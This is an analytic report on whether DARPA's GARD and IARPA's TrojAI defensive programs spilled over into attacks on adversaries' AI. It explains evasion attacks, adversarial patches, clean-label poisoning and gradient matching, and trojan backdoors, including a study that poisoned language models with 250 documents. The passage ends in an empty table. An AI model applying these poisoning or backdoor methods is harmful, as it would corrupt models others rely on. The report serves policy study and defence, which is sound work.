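# Did Defensive AI Security Research Become Offensive? DARPA's GARD, IARPA's TrojAI and Attacks on Adversaries' AI

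## How machine learning is attacked, and what counts as offensive spillover

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine learning systems and of defenses against them. The field grew quickly after 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to compute small changes to an input that make a model misclassify it. From 2019, the US government funded two large defensive programs.

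GARD was a program of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, on defenses against manipulated inputs and training data. DARPA's founding document, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), outlines four years of work on a theory of why models are vulnerable, defenses against broad classes of attack, and a testbed to measure those defenses.

TrojAI (Trojans in Artificial Intelligence) was a program of IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. It dealt with hidden behavior that someone plants in a model before the user receives it. Work on detecting such behavior began in 2020, and from 2022 the program also worked on removing it, according to the program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026).

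Both programs needed attacks to test defenses, and an attack that defeats an American model in a test might also defeat someone else's. How likely that is depends on the kind of attack and what the attacker knows about the target.

### Evasion

A classifier is a function f that turns an input x, such as the pixel values of a photograph, into a label. The loss function L(f(x), y) measures how far the output is from the correct answer y. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, until the loss is small. In an evasion attack, the attacker leaves the weights unchanged and looks for a small change d to the input that makes the loss as large as possible.

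maximize L(f(x + d), y), with no single input changing by more than ε

The limit ε keeps the change d too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered input x + d an adversarial example. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, such as "bus" for a tank, lowers the loss for that answer instead of raising it for the right one.

A linear classifier shows why small changes can be enough to fool a model. Suppose it multiplies each of 100 inputs by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1, adds up the products and outputs "truck" if the total is above zero. A photograph scores +0.5. An attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight by 0.1 and raises every input that has a negative weight by 0.1. Each change reduces the score by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so all 100 reduce it by 1.0, to −0.5, and the classifier no longer outputs "truck".

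Random noise of the same size does far less, because most of the changes cancel out. If each input moved up or down by 0.1 at random, with equal chance, the score would typically drift by about 0.1, a tenth of the worst case. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the general rule that with n inputs, an average weight of size m and a shift of ε, the score can move by ε × m × n. This limit grows with the number of inputs, even if the change to each one stays the same. With 10,000 inputs and weights of the same size, a shift of 0.001 could move the score as far as a shift of 0.1 did before.

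Because a deep network has no single list of weights that shows the worst direction, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss and changes each input value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method. It takes one pass of the same calculation that trains the network. On images of handwritten digits, with ε at a quarter of the pixel range, the method raised a simple classifier's error rate to 99.9 percent and a deeper network's to 89.4 percent.

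The arithmetic behind the linear explanation is sound, but the explanation is doubtful as a theory of deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its central assumption, that a network behaves almost linearly near an image, and found it false. The network's output was less linear along the direction of the attack than along random directions. The attack still works, but why it works so well is less settled than the example above might suggest.

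The attacks described so far edit a digital file, which is rarely possible when the target is a camera on somebody else's vehicle. Physical attacks change the scene instead. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes printed eyeglass frames that mislead face recognition and black and white stickers that hide road signs from a classifier. The pattern on an adversarial patch of this kind can be as conspicuous as the attacker likes, but it must fit inside a small printed area and keep working as distance, angle and light change. Attackers therefore optimize the pattern over many simulated views to maximize the average loss, a technique called expectation over transformation. Object detectors, which locate things in a scene as well as naming them, are harder to fool than classifiers because the patch has to disrupt the predictions for many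 overlapping candidate boxes of different sizes. DARPA considered physical attacks of prime importance to real systems because they bypass any defense that protects only data already inside the computer.

### Poisoning and trojans

Data poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker adds or alters training examples so that the finished model misbehaves. Some poisoning lowers the model's overall accuracy, which its owner will probably notice. Other attacks target a few chosen inputs, or plant a trojan (also called a backdoor), a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. According to NIST, trojans are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the deployed model's inputs, which is more than evasion requires.

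The historical example is *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which describes a hypothetical user who hands the training of a model to an outside company. The user specifies the network's structure, gets the trained weights back, and checks the model's accuracy on a private set of images. A malicious trainer must deliver a model that passes this check but fails when an image contains a chosen trigger. To do this, the trainer copies some of the training images, adds the trigger to the copies, gives them the wrong label, and trains the model on the originals and copies together.

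The researchers tried it on a detector for US traffic signs with three triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note: a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower. The trojaned detectors misclassified between 90 and 94 percent of the marked stop signs as speed limit signs. On clean images their average accuracy was 87 to 90 percent, against 90 percent for a detector without a trojan, so the user's check would have revealed little. The researchers also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the model classified it as a speed limit sign with 95 percent confidence. This was more a demonstration than a field test, since it used only one sign.

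The trojan also survived retraining for a new task. Gu and colleagues retrained the US network on clean images of Swedish signs, as a user who had downloaded it might do. The new model scored 74.9 percent on clean signs and 61.6 percent on signs with the trigger. A model retrained from a network without the trojan lost only about two and a half points when the same trigger appeared. When Gu and colleagues strengthened the connections that respond to the trigger twentyfold before retraining, the score on signs with the trigger fell to 45.1 percent and the score on clean signs fell to 68.3 percent.

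Military uses of trojans are easy to imagine. IARPA's program page, *TrojAI*, gives the example of a model that tells soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, and a trojan that makes it classify anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian. Reese and colleagues report that in object detectors, a trigger can delete the box around the object that carries it. In their example, the detector finds every zebra in a herd except the one with the trigger patch.

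Later research on language models has made poisoning look easier. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data containing a fixed number of poisoned documents. A hundred documents were too few, but with 250, every model produced gibberish after the trigger phrase and behaved normally without it. Those 250 documents were 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. The old assumption was that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make the biggest models impractical to poison. However, gibberish is a crude effect, and in a related experiment with a different trojan, further training on clean text slowly weakened the trojan. The researchers also placed the documents in the training data themselves, whereas an outsider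 would have to get a developer to collect them.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights, and can compute the gradient directly. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and read the outputs, but according to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than a thousand queries.

An attacker who can neither see a model's weights nor query it can still try a transfer attack. The attacker trains a substitute model for the same task, runs a white-box attack on it, and hopes that the result also fools the real target. It often does, because models that learn the same task tend to divide up their inputs in similar ways, but it works less often than an attack computed on the target itself. In tests on handwritten digits by Goodfellow and colleagues, attack images computed on a network fooled that same network 89.4 percent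 of the time, while images computed on a second network, trained to resist attacks, fooled the first 40.9 percent of the time.

Transfer will usually be the realistic way to attack a rival state's military system. Outsiders don't have the weights of the model inside a foreign drone unless they capture one or its makers built it on a public model, and they can't send it a thousand test images. DARPA called attacks under these conditions "blind attacks" in 2019 and noted that researchers had rarely considered them. Most published success rates therefore come from conditions much easier for the attacker than a battlefield would be.

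Real attackers may also not need mathematical optimization. NIST describes a commercial phishing-page detector that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Researchers reviewed them and found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking and blurring, without any optimization. Where such simple methods work, a sophisticated attack from a government program adds little.

### Why a defense needs an attack

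Accuracy under attack is a number that does not exist until someone attacks. GARD's own scores make this plain. Let N be a model's accuracy with no attack, P its accuracy under attack with no defense, B its accuracy under attack with an older, standard defense, and M its accuracy under attack with the new one. DARPA scored defenses by two ratios:

share of the lost accuracy recovered = (M − P) / (N − P)

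improvement over the standard defense = (M − P) / (B − P)

If an attack cuts accuracy from 90 percent to 10 percent, and the standard defense raises it to 38 percent and a new one to 66 percent, the new defense has recovered 56 of the 80 lost points, a ratio of 0.7. That is twice the 28 points the standard defense recovered. Both results are right at the threshold of the goals DARPA set for images in GARD's second phase. Without an attack, N equals P, so the first ratio has a denominator of zero and is undefined.

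Testing a defense with a weak attack is nearly as bad as testing it with none. If the attack lowers accuracy only from 90 to 85 percent and the defense restores it to 88, the defended model is just two points below its accuracy without an attack. That result looks excellent but is little evidence that the defense works. DARPA warned that teams could game this gap, N − M, by using a weak attack. The field's history supports the warning, since researchers have repeatedly published defenses that later failed against adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed with knowledge of the defense. NIST accordingly holds that new defenses need testing against strong adaptive attacks.

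*AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark built on published defenses, tests how well AI agents can break them. The strongest ensemble of agents broke 87 percent of the defenses written like homework exercises and 37 percent of the real ones. These results date from the generation of Claude Opus 4, which later models have long surpassed.

Building a defense also requires attacks. Adversarial training, one of the few defenses that have held up, trains a model on attack images with their correct labels. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this, the error rate on attack images fell from 89.4 percent to 17.9 percent. When they trained on randomly altered images instead, it stayed between 86 and 91 percent. Testing a trojan detector likewise requires models known to contain trojans, and TrojAI's test teams made thousands of them.

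### Offensive spillover

Defensive programs routinely produce attacks, so the existence of attacks alone does not show that a program became offensive. Offensive spillover occurs when research funded for defense creates a capability to attack another party's AI, or makes that capability available sooner or in a more usable form. This definition breaks down into five questions that evidence can answer.

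1. Did program money pay for the item? Contracts, acknowledgments in papers and the agencies' own lists of outputs usually answer this. DARPA's *GARD*, the agency's page on the program, credits its researchers with a testbed, a toolbox, a dataset of adversarial patches and a set of practice defenses.
2. Was it new? An attack can be new as a method. It can also be an old method that the program turned into working, documented code, which counts for as much as it saves an attacker in time and skill. The part that would not have existed, or not as soon, without the program is its additionality.
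3. Did anyone release it or hand it on? Publication leaves a record. A quiet transfer to a military unit or an intelligence agency may leave none, so silence in public sources is weak evidence that no transfer took place.
4. Does it work on a real foreign system? Success against a public research model is a hint and no more. DARPA's notice for a later program, in a copy carried by SAM Daily (2025), concedes that researchers typically test such attacks under "relatively pristine control" compared with a battlefield.
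5. Has anyone used it on one? Only an official admission, a credible incident report or recovered equipment would show this.

If the answers to the first three questions are yes, the item is an attack resource that came out of defensive research. If the fourth answer is also yes, it is offensive spillover in the full sense. If the fourth question has no answer, the spillover is plausible at best. The fifth question is about conduct, and the capability is just as real even if the answer is always no.

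The definition leaves out intent because a file of attack code does the same thing whoever runs it, and because intentions are the part of the record that outsiders can check least. A result can therefore count as offensive even if nobody at DARPA wanted a weapon, which some readers will think is a mistake. Leaving out intent also risks counting every published paper as a weapon, and the second and fourth questions are there to prevent that.

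### Three test cases

The first example is a patch on one's own truck that makes an enemy drone overlook it. A soldier would reasonably call this defensive, because it protects a truck and harms nobody, much as camouflage netting does. It still counts as an attack on another party's AI, because the model that fails belongs to the enemy. If research funded for defense made the patch possible, or made it possible sooner, it is offensive spillover. The patch might not work, because its designers would probably not have the drone's model and would have to develop the patch on substitute models, relying on it to transfer to the real one. Success against a commercial detector on a test range would therefore leave the fourth question open.

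A red team that attacks its own side's vehicle is not an example of offensive spillover. DARPA's SABER program, which probes AI-enabled battlefield systems, does this kind of testing. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), DARPA told applicants that the winning teams would together form an AI red team. The target belongs to the side that is testing it, its owner has agreed, and the attackers can have white-box access on request. The tools have to be judged separately because they outlast the test. DARPA also told applicants that a key output was a scalable framework or toolkit that could persist beyond the program. If someone later turns that toolkit on a foreign vehicle, all five questions apply to it, and its record against American vehicles will be informative only to the extent that the foreign and American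 vehicles share components, such as the same public detection model.

The hardest case is a trojan detector that finds a flaw in a foreign model while an agency is checking whether the model is safe to use. The output depends on the method. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters and only labels the model suspicious or not, which is of little help to an attacker. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that sets off the misbehavior, and if it succeeds, the agency has that pattern. The pattern can exist even if nobody planted it. TrojAI's researchers found that models often pick up "natural trojans", trigger-like weaknesses that come from shortcuts in the training data, and Reese and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could exploit these just like deliberate ones.

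At that point inspection has produced an attack. The attack becomes a capability once the pattern works on the foreign system in service, whether the agency plans to warn the model's makers, avoid the model or keep the pattern for later. Software vulnerabilities raise the same problem, since the finder's plans do not change what the finder can do. To inspect a model, the agency needs a copy of it, which it can download if the developer has published the weights and would otherwise have to steal or capture. Published foreign weights are easiest to find for large language models, but Reese and colleagues judge that the number of possible text inputs makes the traditional detection methods computationally infeasible for these models.

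## The programs' written limits and the Pentagon's interest in adversaries' weaknesses, 2018 to 2020

The 2019 calls for proposals for DARPA's GARD and IARPA's TrojAI limited the attack research that the agencies would fund. In the same period, a Pentagon advisory board was studying how to make other countries' autonomous systems fail, and it later recommended that DARPA research this too.

### GARD's rules on attacks

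Program manager Hava Siegelmann argued in DARPA's 2019 announcement of GARD, *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence*, that researchers had "rushed ahead" with machine learning and paid little attention to its weaknesses. She wanted defenses in place before attack methods, then still in their infancy, became more destructive.

The call followed six days later, on February 12. In it, DARPA said that GARD would use only published attacks and that performers, the research teams under contract, were not to develop new ones for their research. DARPA also ruled out extending the work to military datasets or attacking military or other government systems, without distinguishing American systems from foreign ones. The test scenarios were not to imitate any particular Defense Department system. DARPA explained these restrictions by describing GARD as basic research on the limits of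 machine learning in general.

These limits suggest that DARPA did not design GARD as a weapons program under another name, since they would have excluded a team that wanted to work out how to blind a Russian drone. But DARPA also ordered work that was likely to make attacks easier to use. It planned to pay one contractor to build the testbed, and that contractor would have to maintain a library of code for published attacks. The government would choose the first attacks and periodically revise the selection. The contractor would add new attacks as researchers published them, adapting them where necessary, "for example, to the physical world or in black box conditions".

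A paper on an attack gives equations and a success rate on one or two datasets. To use the attack, somebody has to write the code, find settings that work and get it running on other models. A maintained library does this once for everyone. Adapting an attack goes further, and researchers often publish the result as a new attack when they turn a change to a file's pixels into a printed patch or make a white-box method work without the gradient. DARPA's one-sentence ban did not define "novel", so it is unclear from the call how much adaptation was allowed.

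There were also few published attacks in some areas that DARPA wanted to test. According to the call, the literature contained no physical audio attacks, although audio was one of the three kinds of input that the testbed had to handle. No one had yet introduced attacks on systems that combine several kinds of sensor, or several deception attacks running in parallel. DARPA planned to explore both in the later phases.

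Adaptive attacks are a harder case because each is tailored to a particular defense. Nobody can have published one against a defense that a GARD team has just finished. An evaluator can adapt a published method to the new defense, but that takes skill and some invention. Under a strict reading of the ban, GARD's teams could not have tested their own defenses in the way specialists consider necessary.

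DARPA said that if published attacks ran short, the government would negotiate "appropriate changes to the statement of work", the part of a contract that sets out what a team must do. This wording could have covered either allowing a team to develop attacks or dropping the research that had no attack to test it. GARD researchers did publish their own attack methods between 2019 and 2024, so the ban was not absolute in practice.

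DARPA expected GARD applicants to propose fundamental research, which scientists normally publish and share, and did not anticipate restricting it. Foreign organizations could take part if they complied with export controls and security rules. The main exception to open publication was research highly likely to disclose the performance of military systems or manufacturing technologies critical to defense, which a team would need DARPA's permission to publish. Most of GARD's attack work would therefore reach the US military and its rivals at the same time. The exception also limits what outsiders can conclude if the public record shows no work on military systems, because those are the results DARPA would have held back.

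DARPA wanted the testbed to be usable by other organizations and "ready for transition" by the third phase. Transition is the Pentagon's word for handing research over to people who will use it. The ban on military data therefore covered the research but not what later users might do with the software.

### What GARD's scores measure

Besides the two ratios for scoring defenses, DARPA's call includes a measure for the attack itself. Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time (N) and an attack cuts this to 10 percent (P). The baseline defense raises it to 35 percent (B), and a new defense raises it to 60 percent (M).

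effectiveness of the attack = N − P = 80 points

defense figure of merit = (M − P) / (N − P) = 50 / 80 = 0.625

improvement over baseline = (M − P) / (B − P) = 50 / 25 = 2

DARPA set a target for both ratios in each phase. The target for the figure of merit was the same for every kind of input, but from the second phase on, the target for improvement over baseline was higher for sound and video.

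| Phase | Length | Figure of merit | Improvement, images | Improvement, sound and video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 18 months | 0.7 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 18 months | 0.95 | 3 | 100 |

In the image-model example, the new defense would pass the first phase, which required 42.5 percent accuracy under attack, but fail the second, which required 66 percent. The third phase required 86 percent, only four points below the model's accuracy with no attack. That was very ambitious in 2019. DARPA itself described growing pessimism in the field and a suspicion that defenses were much harder to design than attacks.

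The attack in the example lowers the score by 80 points, so the new defense can hardly win back more than 80. The ratio can therefore reach the target of 100 for sound and video only if the baseline wins back 0.8 points or less. DARPA's suggested baseline was a well-known form of adversarial training, which the agency presumably expected to be almost useless on sound and video. The targets also had to be "in the 90th percentile" of the scores from random samples of inputs. Read literally, this requires only the best tenth of the samples to reach the target, which is probably not what DARPA intended.

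The 80 points, DARPA's own measure of how effective an attack is, would be the most useful figure to someone interested in attacks. The gap between N and M, 30 points here, is the damage the attack still does when the new defense is running. DARPA also wanted evaluators to consider whether an attack needs white-box access, how many queries it makes and how many poisoned samples it requires. A full set of GARD results would rank attacks by their strength and what they require, as well as ranking defenses. The ranking could help an attacker choose a method, but because it would come from research models and non-military data, it would be weak evidence of how the method performs against a foreign military system.

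DARPA barred any organization that won a contract for defenses from also winning the testbed contract, a sensible precaution against teams grading their own work. The rule also meant that a large part of one contractor's job was implementing attacks, and that this contractor had no defense of its own that would look better if it implemented them badly.

### TrojAI's rules on attacks

The U.S. Army Research Office, which ran the TrojAI competition with IARPA, published its *Broad Agency Announcement for TrojAI* on May 2, 2019. The two agencies wanted software that inspects a finished model and estimates the probability that it contains a trojan, so that the user can decide whether to deploy it. They argued that securing the training data was unrealistic because modern datasets can run to a billion items and many users get their models from vendors or public repositories. They planned a modest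 two-year effort, with 8 to 10 senior researchers working a fifth of their time and 16 to 20 students and postdocs a year.

A test team separate from the performers would supply the trojaned models. For the first stage, the U.S. Army Research Office described about 1,000 public reference models, half of them with trojans, and another 100 that the test team would keep hidden for scoring. The models sorted small images into five classes. Each trigger was a single-color polygon with at most 12 sides that covered 2 to 25 percent of the object in the image. The test team would release the triggers and affected classes for the public models. A performer's software would have 24 hours to examine the hidden set, or about 15 minutes per model.

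The score was the negative logarithm of the probability that the software gave to the correct answer, so lower was better. Software that gives a trojaned model a 90 percent chance of having a trojan scores 0.105. If the model is clean, the same estimate scores 2.303, so confident mistakes raise the score sharply. Guessing 50 percent every time scores 0.693. The goal for each stage was to halve that score to 0.347. Software would get about that score by always giving the correct answer a probability of 71 percent. Unlike GARD's formulas, this one has no term for the strength of the attack.

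IARPA and the Army put new forms of trojan attack out of scope for TrojAI, including attacks designed to escape detection. But as in GARD, the program could use attacks that others published before or during its run. The ban probably withheld little from anyone, because the known methods were already easy to use. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) was working on TrojAI when research manager Mike Wolmetz recalled, in its *APL and the Intelligence Community Tackle Malware in the Age of AI*, an early proof of concept from the year before. An APL researcher had trained a backdoor into a copy of a popular network within hours, and the network then classified anyone wearing the trigger as a teddy bear.

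The restrictions on the detection methods are more suggestive. Performers could not examine the training data or logs, compare the model with a known clean copy, or rely on knowing how the attacker had inserted the trojan. The software received only the model's weights and code, and perhaps a few normal inputs. The Army office had in mind a customer who had bought or commissioned a model. But an intelligence agency with a downloaded or captured foreign model would also have the weights and no record of how it was trained, so software that met the terms of the call would suit the agency too.

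The required outputs suggest that this was not the purpose. Detectors had to report a probability, and they could earn an optional extra score by identifying which classes a trojan confused. With five classes, that meant choosing among 20 ordered pairs. Neither output includes the trigger, which an attacker needs, although a detector that works by trigger inversion will produce one along the way.

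The call also addresses mistakes that a model makes without any tampering. The Army office expected detectors to raise false alarms over adversarial examples, some of which fool a model just as a trigger does. It wanted the test team to train the models, where possible, with the latest methods for making such weaknesses rarer. The program's designers in 2019 treated these flaws as a nuisance, but someone looking for ways to attack foreign models would want to collect them, because exploiting them requires no access to the model's training.

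TrojAI's publication terms were even more open than GARD's. Applicants had to propose unclassified fundamental research. IARPA wanted the source code released regularly during the program in a public repository, with documentation and a permissive license. After the program ended, it planned to publish the performers' research discussions with each other and with IARPA, including those on Slack and an email list. Reese and colleagues later described this openness as a hallmark of IARPA's approach, but acknowledged that the program had engaged outside researchers less than they had hoped.

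Both agencies restricted new attacks, and DARPA also restricted military targets. Neither tried to keep known attacks from becoming easier to use, and both planned to pay for code or models that would have that effect. The written limits therefore make a newly invented weapon less likely, but they don't rule out the more ordinary kind of offensive spillover, in which an existing method becomes available sooner or works better.

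### The counter-autonomy study

The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the secretary of defense, was interested in adversaries' AI before either program began. In a study of autonomy, the board warned that rivals would use autonomous systems against US forces, and that such systems would also offer new openings to attack (Defense Science Board, 2016). Its examples were deceiving a system's rules, overloading the processors in a swarm of vehicles, and disrupting the supply chain. It recommended a permanent red team and a community of specialists to develop countermeasures and test them on imitation adversary systems.

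The board also complained that the Pentagon's work in this area was fragmented and often secret, so offensive and defensive programs learned little from each other. Its remedy was to "share the knowledge gained from both sides of the offense–defense paradigm". In effect, it recommended deliberate spillover in both directions. But the board was writing about autonomy in general three years before GARD, and its concerns were broader than adversarial examples or trojans.

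On June 18, 2018, Michael Griffin, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told the Defense Science Board to set up a task force on "counter autonomy". According to Inside Defense, Griffin wanted it to assess the threat to US forces and the gaps in their capabilities, and to recommend possible requirements for new weapon systems. James MacStravic had already ordered a similar study as acting acquisition chief, according to Inside Defense's *DOD calls DSB new strategic counter autonomy assessment*. Griffin expected the work to take 9 to 12 months, with a final report up to three months later, according to ExecutiveGov's *DoD Instructs Defense Science Board to Convene Task Force on Autonomous Threats*. The public summary came out in September 2020, more than two years after the order.

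Meanwhile, the board's general outlook had shifted toward favoring offense more. In a study of strategic surprise published while the task force was at work, the Defense Science Board (2019) listed defense against autonomous systems among ten areas that the Pentagon might regret neglecting. It also argued that credible deterrence is almost always more cost-effective than defense, and that the US should use disruptive offensive capabilities to achieve that deterrence.

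In the summary of its counter-autonomy study, the Defense Science Board (2020) defined counter autonomy as anything that could make an autonomous system fail in its mission. This includes shooting the system down, hacking it, confusing its sensors, poisoning its data and causing its operator to lose trust in it. GARD dealt with two of these, confused sensors and poisoned data. The term also covered protecting American systems from the same attacks.

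The board wanted the US to protect its own systems from brittleness and also to "discover and prepare to exploit vulnerabilities and brittleness in adversary systems". Brittleness here means a tendency to fail abruptly when conditions change, which adversarial examples illustrate well. The board recommended directing DARPA and the armed services' laboratories to create research and development on counter autonomy. It also called for a single senior official in charge of the subject, red teams for every domain of warfare, and guidelines for making American systems more resilient.

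This is documentary evidence that senior Pentagon advisers wanted research on attacking other countries' AI while GARD and TrojAI were under way, but it is much weaker evidence about the two programs. The board only advises, and its reports do not necessarily represent the Pentagon's position. The summary mentions neither program. The dates also do not fit the simple explanation that the study shaped the programs, because DARPA published GARD's call, which banned novel attacks, 19 months before the board recommended that DARPA take up counter autonomy.

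The task force also had trouble finding any US government programs that focused on counter autonomy, apart from the many directed at drones. DARPA's John Everett was one of its government advisers, so the members could easily have learned about GARD. Their difficulty would be strange if they had thought of GARD and TrojAI as ways to attack adversaries' AI. It is a little strange anyway, because their own definition of counter autonomy included protecting American systems. Perhaps they meant only programs aimed at enemy systems, or left classified ones out of a public document.

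In the summary, the board replaced one of the six recommendations, on intelligence, with the words "Sensitive content". According to Armistead (2020), *Defense Science Board Counter Autonomy Report Executive Summary*, a synopsis published by a Pentagon information center, the missing text is in the full report. The board's 2016 study may hint at the subject, because in it the board openly asked the Pentagon's intelligence chief to give higher priority to collecting and analyzing information on foreign autonomous systems. A similar request would make sense here, since an attacker needs to know which models and sensors the other side uses. But the missing text could as easily concern the protection of American secrets, and nothing public connects it to TrojAI, which IARPA ran for the intelligence agencies. US officials later discussed attacks on rivals' AI more openly in the counter-AI plans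 of 2024 to 2026.

### The same institutions on both sides

Two institutions with members on the study's task force also worked on TrojAI. James Gosler and Ashley Llorens were from Johns Hopkins APL, and Paul Nielsen was from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* lists both institutions among the program's test and evaluation partners, along with NIST and Sandia National Laboratories. These partners built the datasets and analyzed how well the performers' detectors worked.

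Llorens, the head of APL's Intelligent Systems Center, said in Johns Hopkins APL's *APL's Chief of Intelligent Systems Weighs in on Artificial Intelligence* that the task force would consider how to make American systems more robust "while countering adversary use of those same technologies". Llorens also saw the advisory posts as a chance to help guide the thinking and investments of the laboratory's sponsors. So at least one of the institutions that tested for TrojAI had a senior manager who was thinking about both protecting American AI and countering adversaries' use of it, and who was in a position to advise the people who pay for research.

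That makes it plausible that knowledge passed between the two efforts, but does not show that any did. Both institutions are large and get most of their funding from defense work, and their people sit on many Pentagon panels. Nielsen had co-chaired the 2016 study long before TrojAI existed. TrojAI's final report, by Reese and colleagues, lists none of the three members among its test team authors. Showing a transfer would take more specific evidence, such as a contract for counter-autonomy work that builds on TrojAI's tools, or a researcher who took an unpublished method from one project to the other.

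The overlap in staff also matters less because both programs planned to publish most of what they made. A Pentagon office that wanted GARD's attack code or TrojAI's reference models would not need a contact at APL to get them. Shared staff could add practical knowledge that seldom reaches a public repository, such as which attacks fail outside the laboratory and settings that took weeks to find.

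## Attack methods published by GARD researchers, 2019 to 2024

DARPA told GARD's research teams in 2019 not to develop novel attacks, but at least four papers from 2020 to 2024 present new attacks and acknowledge GARD funding. Three, all co-written by Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland, show how to poison training images. The fourth, mostly by researchers at Intel, is about evasion attacks on cameras.

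### Which papers GARD helped pay for

*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2022) cites two GARD contracts by number, the firmest link to the program among the four papers. (It studies image classifiers and is unrelated to Anthropic's 2024 study of language models, which has almost the same title.) *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) lists GARD first among the programs that supported the work. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) credits GARD and four other funders with supporting Goldstein and his students, which ties the program to the people more than to the attack. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Xu, Szyller and colleagues, 2024) reports partial support from DARPA and gives the number of GARD's 2019 call instead of a contract number.

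The three poisoning papers also list other sponsors, including the Office of Naval Research and the National Science Foundation. The lists don't show which grant paid for which part of the work, so they establish at most that GARD helped fund the research.

Two papers that would otherwise belong here are excluded because their acknowledgments do not name GARD. In *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) printed patterns on sweatshirts to hide the wearer from software that detects people. The best shirts worked about half the time against YOLOv2, the detector they were made for, and did much worse against others. Goldstein was also an author, but the acknowledgments name only Facebook AI, which suggests that his group could find money for attack research outside GARD. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) acknowledge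 a DARPA contract without naming the program, but their argument is still relevant to judging GARD's rule.

### Poisoning with correct labels

In the BadNets attack of 2017, a malicious trainer put a visible trigger on some images and labeled them wrongly, so anyone who looked through the training data could have noticed the tampering. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker changes pixels too slightly for most people to see and leaves every label correct.

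Before 2020, this worked only when the victim fine-tuned an already trained network, adjusting it for a new task. The leading older method never succeeded when Huang and colleagues tried it on networks trained from scratch, no matter how many images they altered.

The difficulty is that the attacker has to anticipate the victim's training. Let D be the changes to the training images and w(D) the weights that the victim's model has after training on them. The attacker looks for

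the D that minimizes L(f(target; w(D)), wrong label)

Here the target is one image, such as a photograph of a parrot, and the wrong label might be "dog". An exact solution would require working out how each pixel change affects an entire training run, which is infeasible for a deep network. Huang and colleagues instead estimated the effect over two training steps and averaged it over networks at different stages of training.

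They tested the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. Altering 500 pictures of dogs made newly trained networks classify a chosen picture of a bird as a dog, and they did the same with frogs and airplanes. The attack succeeded 40 to 90 percent of the time, depending on the network and the classes, and overall accuracy barely changed. Fine-tuned models were far easier to poison, needing only about 25 altered images for a 100 percent success rate.

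### Gradient matching

Geiping and colleagues found an approximation that needs much less computation, and *Sleeper Agent* later used it. Training repeatedly moves a model's weights a small step against the gradient of the loss. If an attacker added the target image to the training data with the wrong label, it would produce a gradient, a, and the model would learn that label. Because a person checking the data might notice the mislabeled image, the attacker instead alters correctly labeled images so that their average gradient, p, points in the same direction as a.

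mismatch = 1 − (a · p) / (|a| × |p|)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The mismatch is 0 when they point in the same direction, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. The attacker tries to make the mismatch small without changing any pixel by more than the limit ε.

Suppose a model has only two weights and a is (3, 4). If the gradient p for the unaltered images is (4, −3), then a · p is 12 − 12 = 0, and a small training step on them barely changes the loss for the attacker's wrong label. If the alterations turn p into (4, 3), then a · p is 24, both gradients have length 5, and the mismatch is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04. With a step size of 0.01, that loss falls by about 0.24. Training on the mislabeled image itself would have lowered it by about 0.25.

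Geiping and colleagues prove that ordinary training also lowers the attacker's loss if the gradients of the training loss and the attacker's loss stay aligned throughout and the steps are small enough. The first condition may not hold, because the attacker matches the gradients for one set of weights, while the victim's model passes through many others. The researchers found that the alignment stayed positive on average in a poisoned model, but that training worked against the attacker in a clean one. So there is good evidence that the method works, but no guarantee that it will work on a particular model.

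Geiping and colleagues estimated that poisoning ImageNet, a much larger standard dataset with more than a million training images in 1,000 classes, would take a graphics processor over 500 days with the earlier method. Their own method took less than four hours, making it at least 3,000 times faster. In April 2020, Huang and colleagues had written that the amount of computation their attack required would give researchers time to find defenses. By September, a team with several of the same members had eliminated most of that computation.

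### A trigger that never appears in the training data

Both of these attacks affect one image chosen in advance. Souri and colleagues extended gradient matching to a trojan, so that any image from a chosen class would fool the model once the attacker added a small colorful patch. They computed a gradient from images that carried the patch and the wrong label, then altered clean images so that their gradient matched it. The patch never appears in the training data, so searching the data for unusual patches would find nothing.

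The attack succeeded 85 percent of the time against one common network when 1 percent of the images in CIFAR-10 were altered. With 50 images altered, or 0.1 percent, it succeeded 25 percent of the time. Two older clean-label trojan attacks succeeded about 4 percent of the time on average in a similar test.

The table compares the three poisoning attacks. The column for known architectures shows results when the attacker knew the type of network but not its random starting weights. The other results come from networks of a different type and from Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a model on a customer's images without revealing how.

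| Attack | Dataset | Images altered | Success, known architecture | Success, other architectures | Success on Google's service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
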